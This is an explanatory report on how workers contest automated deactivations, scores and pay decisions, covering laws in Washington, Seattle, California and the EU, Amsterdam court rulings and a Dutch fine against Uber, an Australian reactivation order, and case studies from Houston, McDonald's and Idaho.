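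Under the statute, the panel asks whether the company had just cause for the deactivation. This test suits an innocent driver much better than the Directive's, because he doesn't have to identify a right that the company infringed. The panel's decisions also bind the company, so Washington's law comes closest of the five to authorised correction.

Washington State's right to appeal a deactivation doesn't cover every driver who needs it. Washington State Legislature's *RCW 49.46.300 Transportation network companies* defines an account deactivation as a block or similar restriction that lasts more than three consecutive days. If faulty software locked a driver out for two days every week, the driver would lose 104 days a year and have no deactivation to appeal.

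Uber's agreement also rules out appeals over fraud and other serious accusations. The state's rule provides a partial safeguard by requiring a quick process for deciding whether a deactivation is eligible for appeal. A driver whose mechanic wrote the wrong year on a form might use that process to argue that his case was never about fraud. His chances depend largely on whether the person deciding eligibility looks at the evidence or only at the company's label.

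### Notice and a lawsuit in Seattle

Since January 2025, Seattle has required companies such as Uber Eats and Instacart to base deactivations on a policy reasonably related to safe and efficient operations. According to the City of Seattle's notice to workers, *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights (ABWDR) Ordinance*, workers get 14 days' warning before a deactivation. The company should tell the worker which incidents broke its policy and provide all the records it relied on, so the worker can answer the accusation while still earning.

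The ordinance also requires human review of every deactivation, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle City Council passes bill to protect app-based workers from 'unreasonable deactivation'*. Workers challenging a deactivation must first use the company's internal procedure, and the city advises them to do this within 90 days of receiving notice, as Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Resources* explains. They can sue after using that procedure.

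For now, he may have to, because until June 2027 the city can enforce only the procedural rules. A company could send complete records that plainly showed the courier had done nothing wrong, satisfy the city, and still refuse to reinstate him. A court could examine the reason, but a courier who has just lost his income may not be able to pay a lawyer. In March 2026 a federal appeals court refused to block the ordinance, as Uber and Instacart had asked.

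### California's second attempt

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the first No Robo Bosses Act in October 2025. HR Dive reports that he shared the bill author's concern but objected that the bill imposed notification rules on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools" and didn't directly address misuse. The bill would have covered hiring, promotions and work assignments for employees and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

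The second bill, SB 947, covers only discipline and dismissal. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The earlier versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators weakened the bill before it passed. They removed deactivations, narrowed "worker" to "employee", and replaced a right to a copy of the last 12 months of one's data with a right to a description of that data. They also dropped a clause that would have let workers sue for damages.

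The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use any output that this reviewer finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. If the software played a smaller part, neither rule applies. The law doesn't define "primarily". But if someone shows in a legal case that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the output or that it followed the rules.

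The reviewer may corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as witness interviews, or with the same data that produced the output. A warehouse manager could check a low productivity score against the scanner records behind it. That would reveal an error in the calculation but not a broken scanner, because the scanner's errors would already be in the records. A June 2026 version of the bill had required a human reviewer to conduct an independent investigation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026).

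Another weakness is that the human review finishes before the employee learns of the decision. The notice that informs him must already confirm that a human has corroborated the decision. He can ask for a description of his data and contact someone for more information, but the law doesn't require the employer to consider his response. The review might prevent some wrongful dismissals, but it happens without the person most likely to know what went wrong.

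Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. If a proper review costs an employer $20 in staff time, skipping it saves money unless the chance of a penalty exceeds 4%. The actual deterrent is stronger, because the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can also seek injunctions and punitive damages in court. The Commissioner can order temporary relief during an investigation, which might keep someone in work in the meantime. But employees can't sue under this law themselves, so they depend on an official deciding that their complaint is worth pursuing.

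### Cost, fraud and safety

Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and potential penalties. Careful review costs money, but perhaps not much compared with the harm it can prevent. If a review takes 20 minutes of a €30-an-hour employee's time, it costs €10. If a wrongful suspension costs a courier €1,400, reviews cover their cost if they catch at least one such mistake in every 140 cases. The difficulty is that the platform pays the €10 and the courier saves the €1,400. A rule that also applied to trivial decisions would be harder to defend, and Newsom's objection to the first bill was reasonable on that point.

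Fraud is a better argument for automatic decisions, because a thief can do a lot of damage before a person reviews the case. The Directive requires a human decision before any suspension, which could be expensive for a platform that faces organised fraud at night. A narrow exception for blocks of an hour or two, with automatic expiry and pay for anyone who turned out to be innocent, might have dealt with this with little harm to honest couriers. Companies would have to count repeated blocks together, because otherwise they could use a series of them to suspend someone for much longer.

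Disclosure also creates risks. The Directive requires platforms to tell workers the main parameters of their automated systems and how much each one matters, and some couriers would use this information to avoid detection. A driver who received the full record of a complaint might also work out which passenger had accused him. The laws partly address these risks. The Directive requires courts to have effective ways of protecting confidential evidence, and California requires employers to anonymise other people's information when they describe an employee's data.

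The exceptions differ most on safety. Seattle lets a company deactivate a worker immediately, without 14 days' notice, for egregious misconduct or when the law requires it. The city's summary of workers' rights doesn't exclude these workers from the internal challenge. Uber's agreement in Washington removes the appeal for serious accusations. Both rules protect customers equally quickly by taking the accused worker off the app, but Seattle's leaves him a chance to show that the accusation was false.

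## Rulings: what courts, tribunals and regulators have ordered

European law restricts fully automated decisions, so a company that has removed a driver has good reason to claim that a person was involved. Courts and regulators have tested such claims in a handful of cases.

These cases are not representative of ordinary complaints. Unions and campaign groups backed most of them and presumably picked ones they could win, while companies may settle the ones they expect to lose. Suppose 100 drivers have claims, 60 good and 40 bad, and the court always decides correctly. If the company settles 50 of the good claims and the court hears the rest, 10 of 50 drivers win, a success rate of 20%. If a union instead takes only 20 of the good claims to court and the company fights them all, the rate is 100%.

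Many people also never complain. Nearly two in five residents surveyed by the Dutch data protection authority didn't know they had a right to human intervention in automated decisions, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

### Four drivers and a team in Kraków

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and a competitor, Ola, with help from a British union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). Dutch courts heard the cases because both companies controlled their drivers' data from the Netherlands.

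One case concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, reports that Uber told each of them its decision was final. Three of the four messages gave no details of what the driver had supposedly done.

Uber argued that people had made the decisions. Its software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of its operational risk team then decided what to do. The company's protocols required these employees to analyse other facts as well as the software's output before confirming fraud. A reviewer who followed those protocols would have reviewed the case properly.

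The court wanted evidence that this had happened, but Uber did not explain how its employees had influenced the decisions, and the court saw no sign that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, places the risk team in Kraków and adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block before deciding whether to make it permanent. The appeal judges concluded that Uber had not shown the reviews to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", overturning the lower court's finding (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023). They therefore treated the three decisions as fully automated and found that Uber had broken the law.

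The other driver lost. Nobody disputed that Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, so the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened.

An interview is reasonable evidence that a reviewer had more information than the software's output. It is weaker evidence that the reviewer had authority to change the decision, which European guidance also requires, because an employee can interview a driver for half an hour without having the power to reinstate him. It also doesn't show that the driver's answers affected the outcome. A reviewer who spent that half hour studying trip records instead of calling the driver might have done a better job but found it harder to prove.

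A company could therefore improve its position in court by recording a short call with every driver it removes. The Dutch data protection authority's draft guidance of March 2025 is stricter. According to PPC Land, the regulator expects reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use it when the case warrants it. One way to test this would be to ask the company how often its reviewers had disagreed with the software. If a team had confirmed all 10,000 fraud flags it handled, either the software was extremely accurate or the team was barely reviewing the flags.

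### An order to explain

The three drivers who won had asked for information, and the court ordered Uber to tell them which factors it had taken into account and how much weight these carried in general, in enough detail for them to understand the reasons for the decision. They did not get their accounts back, and the court did not decide whether any of them had committed fraud.

Uber argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help people get around its fraud checks. The court found that a complete refusal was neither proportionate nor necessary, because Uber could give part of the information and keep the rest confidential.

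The interviewed driver did not get this explanation. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the judgments, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, since an algorithm can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision. He prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for information like the drivers' even though the decision wasn't fully automated. Under the Amsterdam ruling, a company that adds a real human reviewer no longer has to explain its software under this provision, so the affected person may lose the information he needs to persuade that reviewer.

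The other two judgments covered more routine uses of software. Drivers asked how Uber matched them with passengers and set fares, and how Ola calculated the probability that a driver was committing fraud. The court granted most of these requests too. In the earlier round, the district court had classed Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions, according to ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*. That finding gave drivers additional rights to challenge a deduction, but it didn't by itself return any money.

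### €4,000 a day

Six months later the case was back in court because Uber had not complied. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that the company had sent two of the drivers further information only about the human review, which the appeal court had dismissed as symbolic. Uber had disclosed nothing meaningful about the profiling, the factors or the logic of the software. It also repeated the argument, which the appeal court had rejected, that the decisions had not been automated.

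On 5 October 2023 the district court held that Uber owed the drivers €4,000 for each day of delay, a total of €584,000 for the 146 days so far. The judge wrote that Uber might be deliberately withholding information to avoid giving insight into its business model. She refused to cap the penalty because she thought its size could persuade the company to comply.

ADCU supported the drivers, so its account is partisan, but the EU agency Eurofound also lists an October ruling against Uber in its record of the case, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). ADCU gives the sum Uber owed at the time of the ruling, but this doesn't show that the drivers received it or that Uber later explained itself.

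The judge may have overestimated the incentive. A penalty of €4,000 a day comes to €1.46 million a year, or about 0.003% of Uber's 2025 turnover of €44.5 billion. If the company believed that disclosure would cost it more than that in fraud, it would save money by paying the penalty and staying silent. But €584,000 split equally would give each driver €292,000, probably several years' income. They would receive it because Uber had failed to explain its decision, regardless of whether they were guilty.

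### Six accounts, by default

In April 2021 six drivers, five British and one Dutch, persuaded Amsterdam's district court that Uber had removed them through automated processing alone. The court ordered Uber to reopen their accounts within a week and pay a total of €3,536.89, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports. The blog describes this money, less than €600 per driver if divided equally, as costs, while ADCU's *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate ‘robo-fired’ drivers* calls it compensation.

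This is the strongest of the Amsterdam orders as written, but it has the weakest evidence behind it. Uber had not appeared in court, so the judges gave a default judgment without hearing its claims about human review. Uber said it had learned of the case only the week before and called the judgment "automatic and not considered", according to IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says*.

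One of the six, Abdifatah Abdalla, needed his private hire licence back as well as his Uber account. Uber had accused him of sharing the account after the app detected two attempts to sign in from different places. A month later Transport for London, which licenses the city's drivers, revoked his licence, so he couldn't drive for Bolt or Kapten either, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*. ADCU reports that Uber routinely notified the licensing authority of such dismissals.

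ADCU says that a London magistrates' court separately ordered Transport for London to return one of the drivers' licences, which it had taken away on the basis of Uber's decision. An order against Uber alone could not have restored the licence, so the driver needed a second court. A company that withdraws an accusation could spare a driver some of this by telling everyone it had passed the accusation to, and a court could order it to do so.

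### The fine of August 2026

The largest penalty so far is the €824,990,000 fine against Uber that the Dutch data protection authority announced on 21 August 2026. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, complained to the authority's French counterpart, CNIL, on behalf of Uber drivers, 171 of them by PPC Land's count. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

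The case covered deactivations between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. It suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, such as apparently taking a detour to increase the fare or accepting a trip without meaning to complete it. It also suspended drivers with low ratings, and closed their accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. Paganini (2026), in *When the Algorithm Fires You*, quotes the Dutch authority as saying, "There was no human assessment here." CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" and says that the two regulators worked together on the checks and analysis of the evidence. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

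Uber disputes much of this. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. Uber called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. In IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), the company also says that it stopped the practices years ago and that its current policies include human review and a chance to dispute a decision. The authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

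The figure of 126 drivers counts only those who lost their accounts because of low ratings in a single year. If the other years were similar, about 630 drivers would have lost their accounts for this reason from 2018 to 2022, which supports Uber's point about scale. But the figure leaves out everyone whom the software suspended for suspected fraud, and even a brief suspension can matter to a driver without savings. The authority has published no count of these suspended drivers.

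The two regulators' statements on fraud cover only temporary suspensions. The Amsterdam appeal court had considered permanent ones, and held that three were automated because Uber couldn't show that its reviewers had meaningfully reviewed the cases. Other drivers whose accounts Uber closed for fraud therefore can't tell from the fine whether the team in Kraków examined their cases properly.

### Where the money goes

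The €825 million fine does not reopen any driver's account, and the money goes to the state rather than to drivers. The amount, equal to about €4.8 million for each of the 171 French drivers, reflects Uber's size as much as anything the drivers lost. The authority set it with reference to the company's worldwide turnover, and it is about 1.85% of that turnover, a little under half of the legal maximum.

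A driver who wants compensation has to bring or join another case. Reuters reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers get their data, is preparing a class action. The regulator's findings could make such a claim easier to prove, but each driver would still have to show what the deactivation cost him. A driver who worked full time for another app during a two-day suspension may have lost very little.

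A second collective action concerns pay. In its 2026 summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the Dutch foundation WIE International accuses Uber of unlawfully letting software set drivers' pay and allocate trips. It claims damages for drivers in seven countries who have worked since December 2020. Oxera, a consultancy the foundation hired, estimates that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset earned less per hour as a result, losing an average of €7,508 a year. These figures are preliminary and come from one side, and they imply that about half the drivers in the dataset did not lose pay. The summons includes no claim over deactivations, so a driver who lost his account in 2019 would get nothing even if the foundation won.

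The fine may be reduced or overturned. PPC Land reports that Uber has appealed it and is still contesting the fines of €10 million and €290 million that the Dutch authority imposed in 2023 and 2024 after the same French complaint. It also cites a May 2026 analysis that found companies had overturned or were challenging close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR. The European Commission has proposed rewriting the rule on automated decisions so that companies could more easily rely on software alone. If that became law, regulators might have no basis for a similar fine over future conduct.

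### A face the software didn't recognise

Uber removed Pa Edrissa Manjang after he had worked for the company in Britain for about a year. Uber asks workers to submit photographs of themselves through its app and uses facial recognition to check that the account holder is the person working. According to Gizmodo's *In 2021, Gig Workers Were Forced to Endure ‘Unprecedented Surveillance’*, Manjang said that the software had failed to recognise him. He is Black, and he knew that such systems often have trouble with people who aren't white. He appealed and insisted that a person look at the photographs, without success.

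A failed identity check is one of the few accusations that an innocent worker can answer almost at once, if the company lets him. Most of the fraud cases depend on trip data that only the company holds, but anyone with access to Manjang's file could have compared the pictures in a minute or asked him to join a video call. A person can also misjudge a face, and Uber had a legitimate reason to check, since someone using another person's account may put a passenger or customer at risk.

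Manjang brought a race discrimination claim to an employment tribunal, with support from Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission and ADCU. Uber denied that automated face checks were the reason he had lost access, and said its checks included human review. The tribunal never tested Uber's account in a final hearing, because the two sides settled in March 2024 for an undisclosed sum.

The settlement gave Manjang money, whereas the Dutch fine compensated no one. But the settlement left the dispute over the software unresolved. Other couriers whom the app fails to recognise can't cite a ruling that the checks discriminate, and they have no way to know what their own claims might be worth. Uber also never had the chance to prove that the checks were sound. Discrimination law did give Manjang a claim that didn't depend on whether a human took part in the decision, because a discriminatory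 result is unlawful even if a person approves it.

### Reactivation in Australia

Australia's Fair Work Commission, the tribunal that also hears ordinary dismissal cases, can order a platform to restore a worker's access. Under a 2024 law, platform workers who are not employees have been able to challenge unfair deactivations there since February 2025. They must have worked through the platform regularly for at least six months, and they have 21 days to apply.

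Under a deactivation code, a platform should give the worker notice, reasons and a chance to respond, and a person has to consider the response. The Commission looks at whether the platform had a valid reason and whether it followed the code. If the deactivation was unfair, the Commission can order the platform to reactivate the worker and make up lost pay. It can't award compensation instead of reactivation, so a worker who has found better work and doesn't want the account back has little to gain.

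In April 2026, a tribunal ordered Uber Eats to reactivate a delivery rider it had removed after his customer rating fell below 85%. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making* reports that the company's employees had focused on the rating and had not considered what the rider said. The tribunal called this "illogical and arbitrary".

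A fixed cut-off is crude. Suppose each customer answers yes or no, the app counts the last 100 answers, and a rider satisfies 88% of his customers in the long run. His score would fall below an 85% cut-off about one time in seven by luck alone. Another rider with the same long-run rate would stay above it, and a reviewer who looks only at the score can't tell that the two are equally good.

The Australian ruling goes further than the Amsterdam judgments. In Amsterdam, Uber lost because it couldn't show that its employees had really taken part, and the driver it had interviewed got nothing. In the Australian case, nobody had to show that software had acted alone. People had made the decision, and the tribunal found that they had made it badly. Being able to argue that people decided badly is much more useful to someone who wants his account back.

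Dozens of drivers have brought claims under the new law, according to the Resource Centre. The tribunal has repeatedly criticised how quickly Uber removes people, but it has also decided some cases in the company's favour. It is too early to calculate a success rate, for the same reasons that overturn rates are hard to interpret elsewhere. Workers with less than six months on a platform can't apply, and they may well be the ones who get false fraud warnings, because the software has so little data about them.

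### Speed, cost and reach

The routes differ most in what the affected person has at the end.

| Route | Speed | Who bore the effort | Reach | What the affected people got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam appeal, 2023 | Uber still in breach six months after the order | Drivers, with a union's support | Uber and Ola drivers who sued | A right to information; €584,000 owed to two of them |
| Amsterdam default judgment, 2021 | One week to comply | Drivers, with a union's support | Six drivers | An order to restore accounts, and €3,536.89 |
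| Dutch fine, 2026 | About six years from the complaint | A rights group and two regulators | Uber's practices across Europe | No account and no money |
| Manjang's settlement, 2024 | More than two years after he told his story publicly | One worker, with a union and a public body | One worker | An undisclosed sum |
| Australian tribunal, 2026 | 21 days to apply | One rider | One rider | An order to restore his account |

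Only the two reinstatement orders are authorised corrections in the full sense, and only if Uber carried them out. A settlement binds the company to pay, but usually without an official ruling on whether the original decision was right. The appeal judgment required Uber to give an explanation, which helps a driver who can afford to use it in another case.

The Australian route should also be the cheapest for the worker, since people can put their own case to the Commission without a lawyer. An individual driver is unlikely to pursue Uber through two levels of Dutch courts and then return to court over an unpaid penalty. The French drivers avoided most of that effort by letting a rights group complain for them, but they could not control the timing. A driver who lost his account in 2018 would have waited eight years for an announcement that a person should have reviewed his case.

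A fine has the widest reach, and it is large enough to change a company's decisions. At the €10 that a 20-minute review costs in the earlier example, €825 million would pay for 82.5 million reviews. But the Dutch authority penalised Uber for having no human in the process, whether or not the drivers had done anything wrong. The cheapest way for another platform to avoid the same penalty is to hire people who approve whatever the software recommends, until somebody sues and a court examines what they did. A tribunal that examines the reason for each deactivation makes this harder, because the platform still loses the case if a reviewer hastily approved a bad decision. But the tribunal's rulings cover only the workers who apply, and a platform that removes thousands of people can afford to reactivate a few dozen.

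None of these orders would have helped Alexandru much when he rang Uber about his fraud warnings. He still had his account, so a tribunal had no deactivation to reverse, and the Dutch fine concerned suspensions and closures. The right to an explanation would have been the most useful, but Uber could have answered that a warning doesn't affect a driver enough to trigger it. He still got an apology after about three months, which was faster than anything the French drivers received.

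## Comparing contested systems: relief for one person and repair of the system

The Australian tribunal restored one rider's account but did not change Uber Eats' rating cut-off. The Dutch fine penalised a practice across Europe without restoring any worker's account. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) collects 43 disputes over automated systems, which give some idea of when a dispute leads to both relief for one person and repair of the system. Most have little to do with managing workers and range from exam grades and welfare payments to facial recognition and military contracts, but two of the employment cases are documented well enough to follow from the complaint to the change.

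### Finding and coding the cases

Pi and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, for words such as "lawsuit", "strike" and "petition", which returned 296 results. They added cases from news reports and two earlier academic studies. Removing duplicates left 87 candidates, and they kept those in which an identifiable challenger had made a specific demand of an identifiable organisation. They stopped when further cases added no new kinds of challenger, response or outcome.

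One researcher coded all 43 cases from press reports, official statements and legal documents, and two others each checked half. The checkers disagreed with the first researcher on 12 cases, mostly because they had found sources that the first had missed. So the coding of a case depends partly on how much people have published about it.

Their list of cases gives the following totals. Most cases count more than once because several groups joined the challenge or the organisation responded in several ways.

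| Challengers | Cases | Responses | Cases | Outcomes | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-interest groups | 31 | Justified the algorithm | 20 | System withdrawn | 16 |
| Affected individuals | 26 | Avoided scrutiny | 16 | Policy or service reformed | 15 |
| Unions, professions, employees | 14 | Denied responsibility | 15 | Compensation | 6 |
| Regulators and oversight bodies | 12 | Denied or played down the harm | 15 | Symbolic change or none | 6 |
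| | | Tried to block the challenge | 9 | Restitution | 5 |
| | | Conceded a little or delayed | 6 | Technical repair | 5 |

Restitution means giving people back what they lost, for example by correcting a grade. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, denied responsibility by arguing that its customers make the hiring decisions. Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, justified an algorithm for grading school-leavers by calling it "robust" and "dependable" shortly before his government abandoned it.

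Thirteen disputes ended in the year they began, and another ten within about two years. Sixteen were still going in 2026, one of them after 14 years.

### Relief and repair together

The same list shows how often relief for individuals came with a repair or withdrawal of the system.

| | System repaired or withdrawn | No such change |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals got restitution or compensation | 5 | 2 |
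| No relief recorded | 16 | 20 |

When individuals got relief, the organisation usually changed the system too, and in the other two cases it reformed its policies. But only 5 of the 21 system changes came with relief for anyone. In three of the other 16 cases, including Apple's plan to scan photographs on its users' phones, opponents stopped the project before it started, so there was nobody to compensate.

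The cases collected here don't show that winning relief for one person usually gets the system repaired. When a company quietly pays someone and changes nothing else, reporters have little to write about, so a collection like this seldom includes such cases. For example, it doesn't include Manjang's settlement with Uber Eats over its face checks.

The number of withdrawals may also be too high, because 14 of the case summaries cite an earlier study by Johnson and colleagues of how organisations come to abandon algorithms. Organisations withdrew the system in 8 of those 14 cases, but in only 8 of the other 29.

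### Houston's teachers and a score nobody could check

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with EVAAS, a "value-added" model owned by the software company SAS. The *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas explains that the model compares the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the statewide average. It then divides the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and teachers who score below −2 fall into the lowest of five bands.

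In 2012 the district made low value-added scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and evaluated principals on whether the district met that goal. A principal who thought a teacher's score was wrong therefore had a reason to keep quiet. Over three years, between 20% and 25% of the teachers rated ineffective left.

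A teacher who suspected an error had almost no way to show it. SAS treated its software as a trade secret, and the district didn't have the code or check the scores. The teachers' expert witness couldn't reproduce the scores, even with much more access than any teacher had. The district admitted mistakes could happen, but it told teachers it couldn't recalculate one score alone. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results.

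In a simplified example, the records of ten teachers show an average student gain of 5 points, but one teacher is wrongly listed at 0 when her students gained 10. Correcting her record raises the average to 6. A colleague whose students gained 5.5 then drops from above average to below it, although his own record has not changed. Among thousands of teachers, one correction would change the average far less, but even a hundredth of a point could move someone into a different band.

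The Houston Federation of Teachers and nine teachers sued in 2014. In 2017, Judge Stephen Smith compared them to two air traffic controllers who had been dismissed over drug tests and couldn't have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court had found those dismissals unfair, and Smith held that teachers likewise needed a way to test their scores. If the scores had to stay secret, he wrote, the remedy was to overturn the policy of basing dismissals on them. He didn't order SAS to reveal its code, whereas the Amsterdam court had ordered Uber to reveal part of its reasoning.

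This ruling only let the claim proceed towards trial. Smith didn't find that any teacher's score was wrong, and he rejected the union's other arguments, including that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching.

The two sides settled in October 2017. According to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to use value-added scores to dismiss teachers who couldn't independently test or challenge them, to set up an advisory panel on appraisals that included teachers, and to pay $237,000 in legal costs. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers’ Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that the district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The lawsuit may have influenced that decision, but no court had ordered it. The district's *2017-2018 TADS Student Performance Handbook* confirms that the district didn't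 use value-added scores that year.

The teachers had not asked for damages, and the settlement terms the union published include no reinstatements. The union's president had identified 12 members whom the district moved to dismiss over low scores. All 12 resigned, retired or took other posts without going through dismissal proceedings, and the settlement came too late to save their jobs.

Test results later regained much of their importance in Houston. Under Houston ISD's *TES At-a-Glance* (2025), student outcomes make up 35% of a teacher's appraisal for 2025–26, and the district awards these points by ranking teachers against others in the same group. Houston Landing reports that the district also plans to use appraisals to help set pay from 2026–27. Many of the new measures are simple percentages, such as the share of students who met a growth target, so a teacher may be able to check her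 own results, but to check her rank she would need the results of everyone else in her group. The 2017 settlement covers dismissal, so it might not help a teacher who lost pay because of a mistaken ranking.

### McDonald's and the overnight shift

McDonald's workers could do most of the arithmetic themselves. *McDonald's wage theft suits* (Zillman, 2014) reports that workers filed six lawsuits in three states in March 2014, accusing the company and some of its franchisees of systematically underpaying them. A complaint filed in California that week concerned five San Francisco Bay Area restaurants owned by a franchisee, Smith Family. Meat+Poultry reports allegations that the software made a consistent error in converting clock records into payroll data and had the wrong legal settings for overtime on overnight shifts.

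An older suit, from 2013, covered the restaurants McDonald's itself ran in California. According to Restaurant Dive, workers alleged that the company counted all of a shift's hours towards the day it began. For example, a cook might work from 10 p.m. on Monday to 6 a.m. on Tuesday, then from 6 p.m. to midnight on Tuesday. If the legal working day starts at midnight, she has worked 12 hours on Tuesday, and the 4 hours beyond the eighth are overtime. The system records 8 hours for Monday and 6 for Tuesday, with no overtime. At $10 an hour and time and a half for overtime, she loses $20.

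Few people would hire a lawyer over $20, but the same setting would underpay everyone who worked such shifts. Top Class Actions reports that the judge in the Bay Area case let the workers sue as a group over miscalculated wages, overtime and uniform costs, but not over missed breaks. This is likely because a payroll error affects everyone the same way, while a missed break depends on the manager and the day. Automation made the workers' case easier in this respect, because they could prove one error for hundreds of people at once.

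Establishing who had to pay was harder. According to Fortune (2016), the judge ruled that McDonald's was not a joint employer of the franchisee's staff but could still be liable if they believed it was their employer. McDonald's then settled for $3.75 million, saying it wanted to avoid the cost of more litigation. The Los Angeles Times reported in *McDonald’s to pay $3.75 million in dispute over worker pay* (2016) that more than 800 workers were to share $1.75 million, or less than $2,200 each, and their lawyers were to get $2 million. The franchisee had already settled for about $700,000.

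The older case took longer and changed more. According to the law firm Cohen Milstein, a court held McDonald's liable for $750,000 in damages and penalties in 2017, and the court approved a $26 million settlement in October 2020. The settlement averages about $684 for each of about 38,000 workers, before any legal fees. McDonald's also agreed to revise some of its timekeeping practices and to train managers and hourly staff on wage rules.

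New settings alone might not have been enough. A summary by another law firm, Faruqi & Faruqi (2019), includes the allegation that the system alerted managers when overtime was due and let them alter the records to avoid paying it. If that is true, managers could correct the data and used that power against the workers, much as one Amazon worker described.

Pi and colleagues list the 2014 suits as over within the year, although they describe the proceedings as ongoing in their summary and the Bay Area settlement came in 2016. They also record no technical repair. If the revised timekeeping from the older suit counted as a technical repair, relief and repair would have occurred together in six of the seven cases instead of five.

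### Fourteen years in Idaho

In 2012 the American Civil Liberties Union sued Idaho's health department over the formula it used to set budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Pi and colleagues report that the state called the formula a trade secret. The plaintiffs then argued, as the Houston teachers later would, that they had no meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts.

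A 2017 settlement required the state to replace the formula and improve people's rights to appeal. In March 2025 a court held the department in contempt over the delays and appointed a special master, an official who oversees compliance. The state still hadn't finished by 2026. Pi and colleagues code the case as a withdrawal still in progress. The case isn't an authorised correction in the full sense until the state finishes the work.

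The British government, by contrast, dropped its grading algorithm within days, partly because it could use the grades schools had already given their pupils. Pi and colleagues find that three other disputes that ended within the year also had a ready alternative. A platform has such an alternative when it can switch a driver's account back on, but replacing its fraud model is closer to Idaho's task.

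An organisation can also use individual relief to avoid changing a system. In Arkansas, where software had sharply cut many people's hours of home care, the state made exceptions for individual plaintiffs while resisting audits and changes to the algorithm.

### What due process gives and private workers lack

The Houston and Idaho plaintiffs relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which binds public bodies but not private employers such as McDonald's or Uber. Even in Houston, the judge first had to find that the teachers had a protected interest in their jobs, which they did because their contracts ran for a fixed term or could end only for good cause.

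Due process let the teachers sue before losing their jobs, since a realistic threat of dismissal was enough to seek an injunction. They also didn't have to prove that a score was wrong, only that they had no meaningful way to find out. A similar rule could have helped Alexandru, the London driver with the false fraud warnings, because the trip data that might have cleared him belonged to Uber. Wage law protected the McDonald's workers only if they could show that the company owed them money.

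A hearing still doesn't guarantee a correction. In April 2026, in a case that involved no algorithm, Houston's school district dismissed Michelle Williams, a teacher and union leader, although a state-appointed examiner had found the evidence against her insufficient. The examiner's finding didn't bind the district. The district had sought to dismiss her once before, and the state had found its evidence lacking then too, according to Pearson (2026), in *HISD terminates contract of teacher, union leader despite state's recommendation*.

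### Disputes that leave no record

A dispute is more likely to enter a collection like this if the people affected had a union, a lawyer or a journalist on their side. Affected individuals acted alone in only two of the 43 cases. In one, Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a fare, and a tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him. In the other, a customer sued McDonald's, accusing it of collecting voiceprints at its drive-throughs, and the lawsuit ended without any change.

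Among disputes that leave a record, successful ones may be easier to find. Loewus counts more than a dozen lawsuits that teachers' unions filed over evaluations around the same time as Houston's, but Pi and colleagues include only the Houston case. Judge Smith discusses three challenges to similar systems in Florida and Tennessee, all of which failed on an argument that the Houston teachers also lost.

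The collection is more useful for learning how correction can happen, because one well-documented case is enough to prove that something is possible. The Houston case shows that a court can protect workers from a secret score without making anyone publish the code. The Idaho case shows that replacing a system can take most of a decade after a state agrees to do it.

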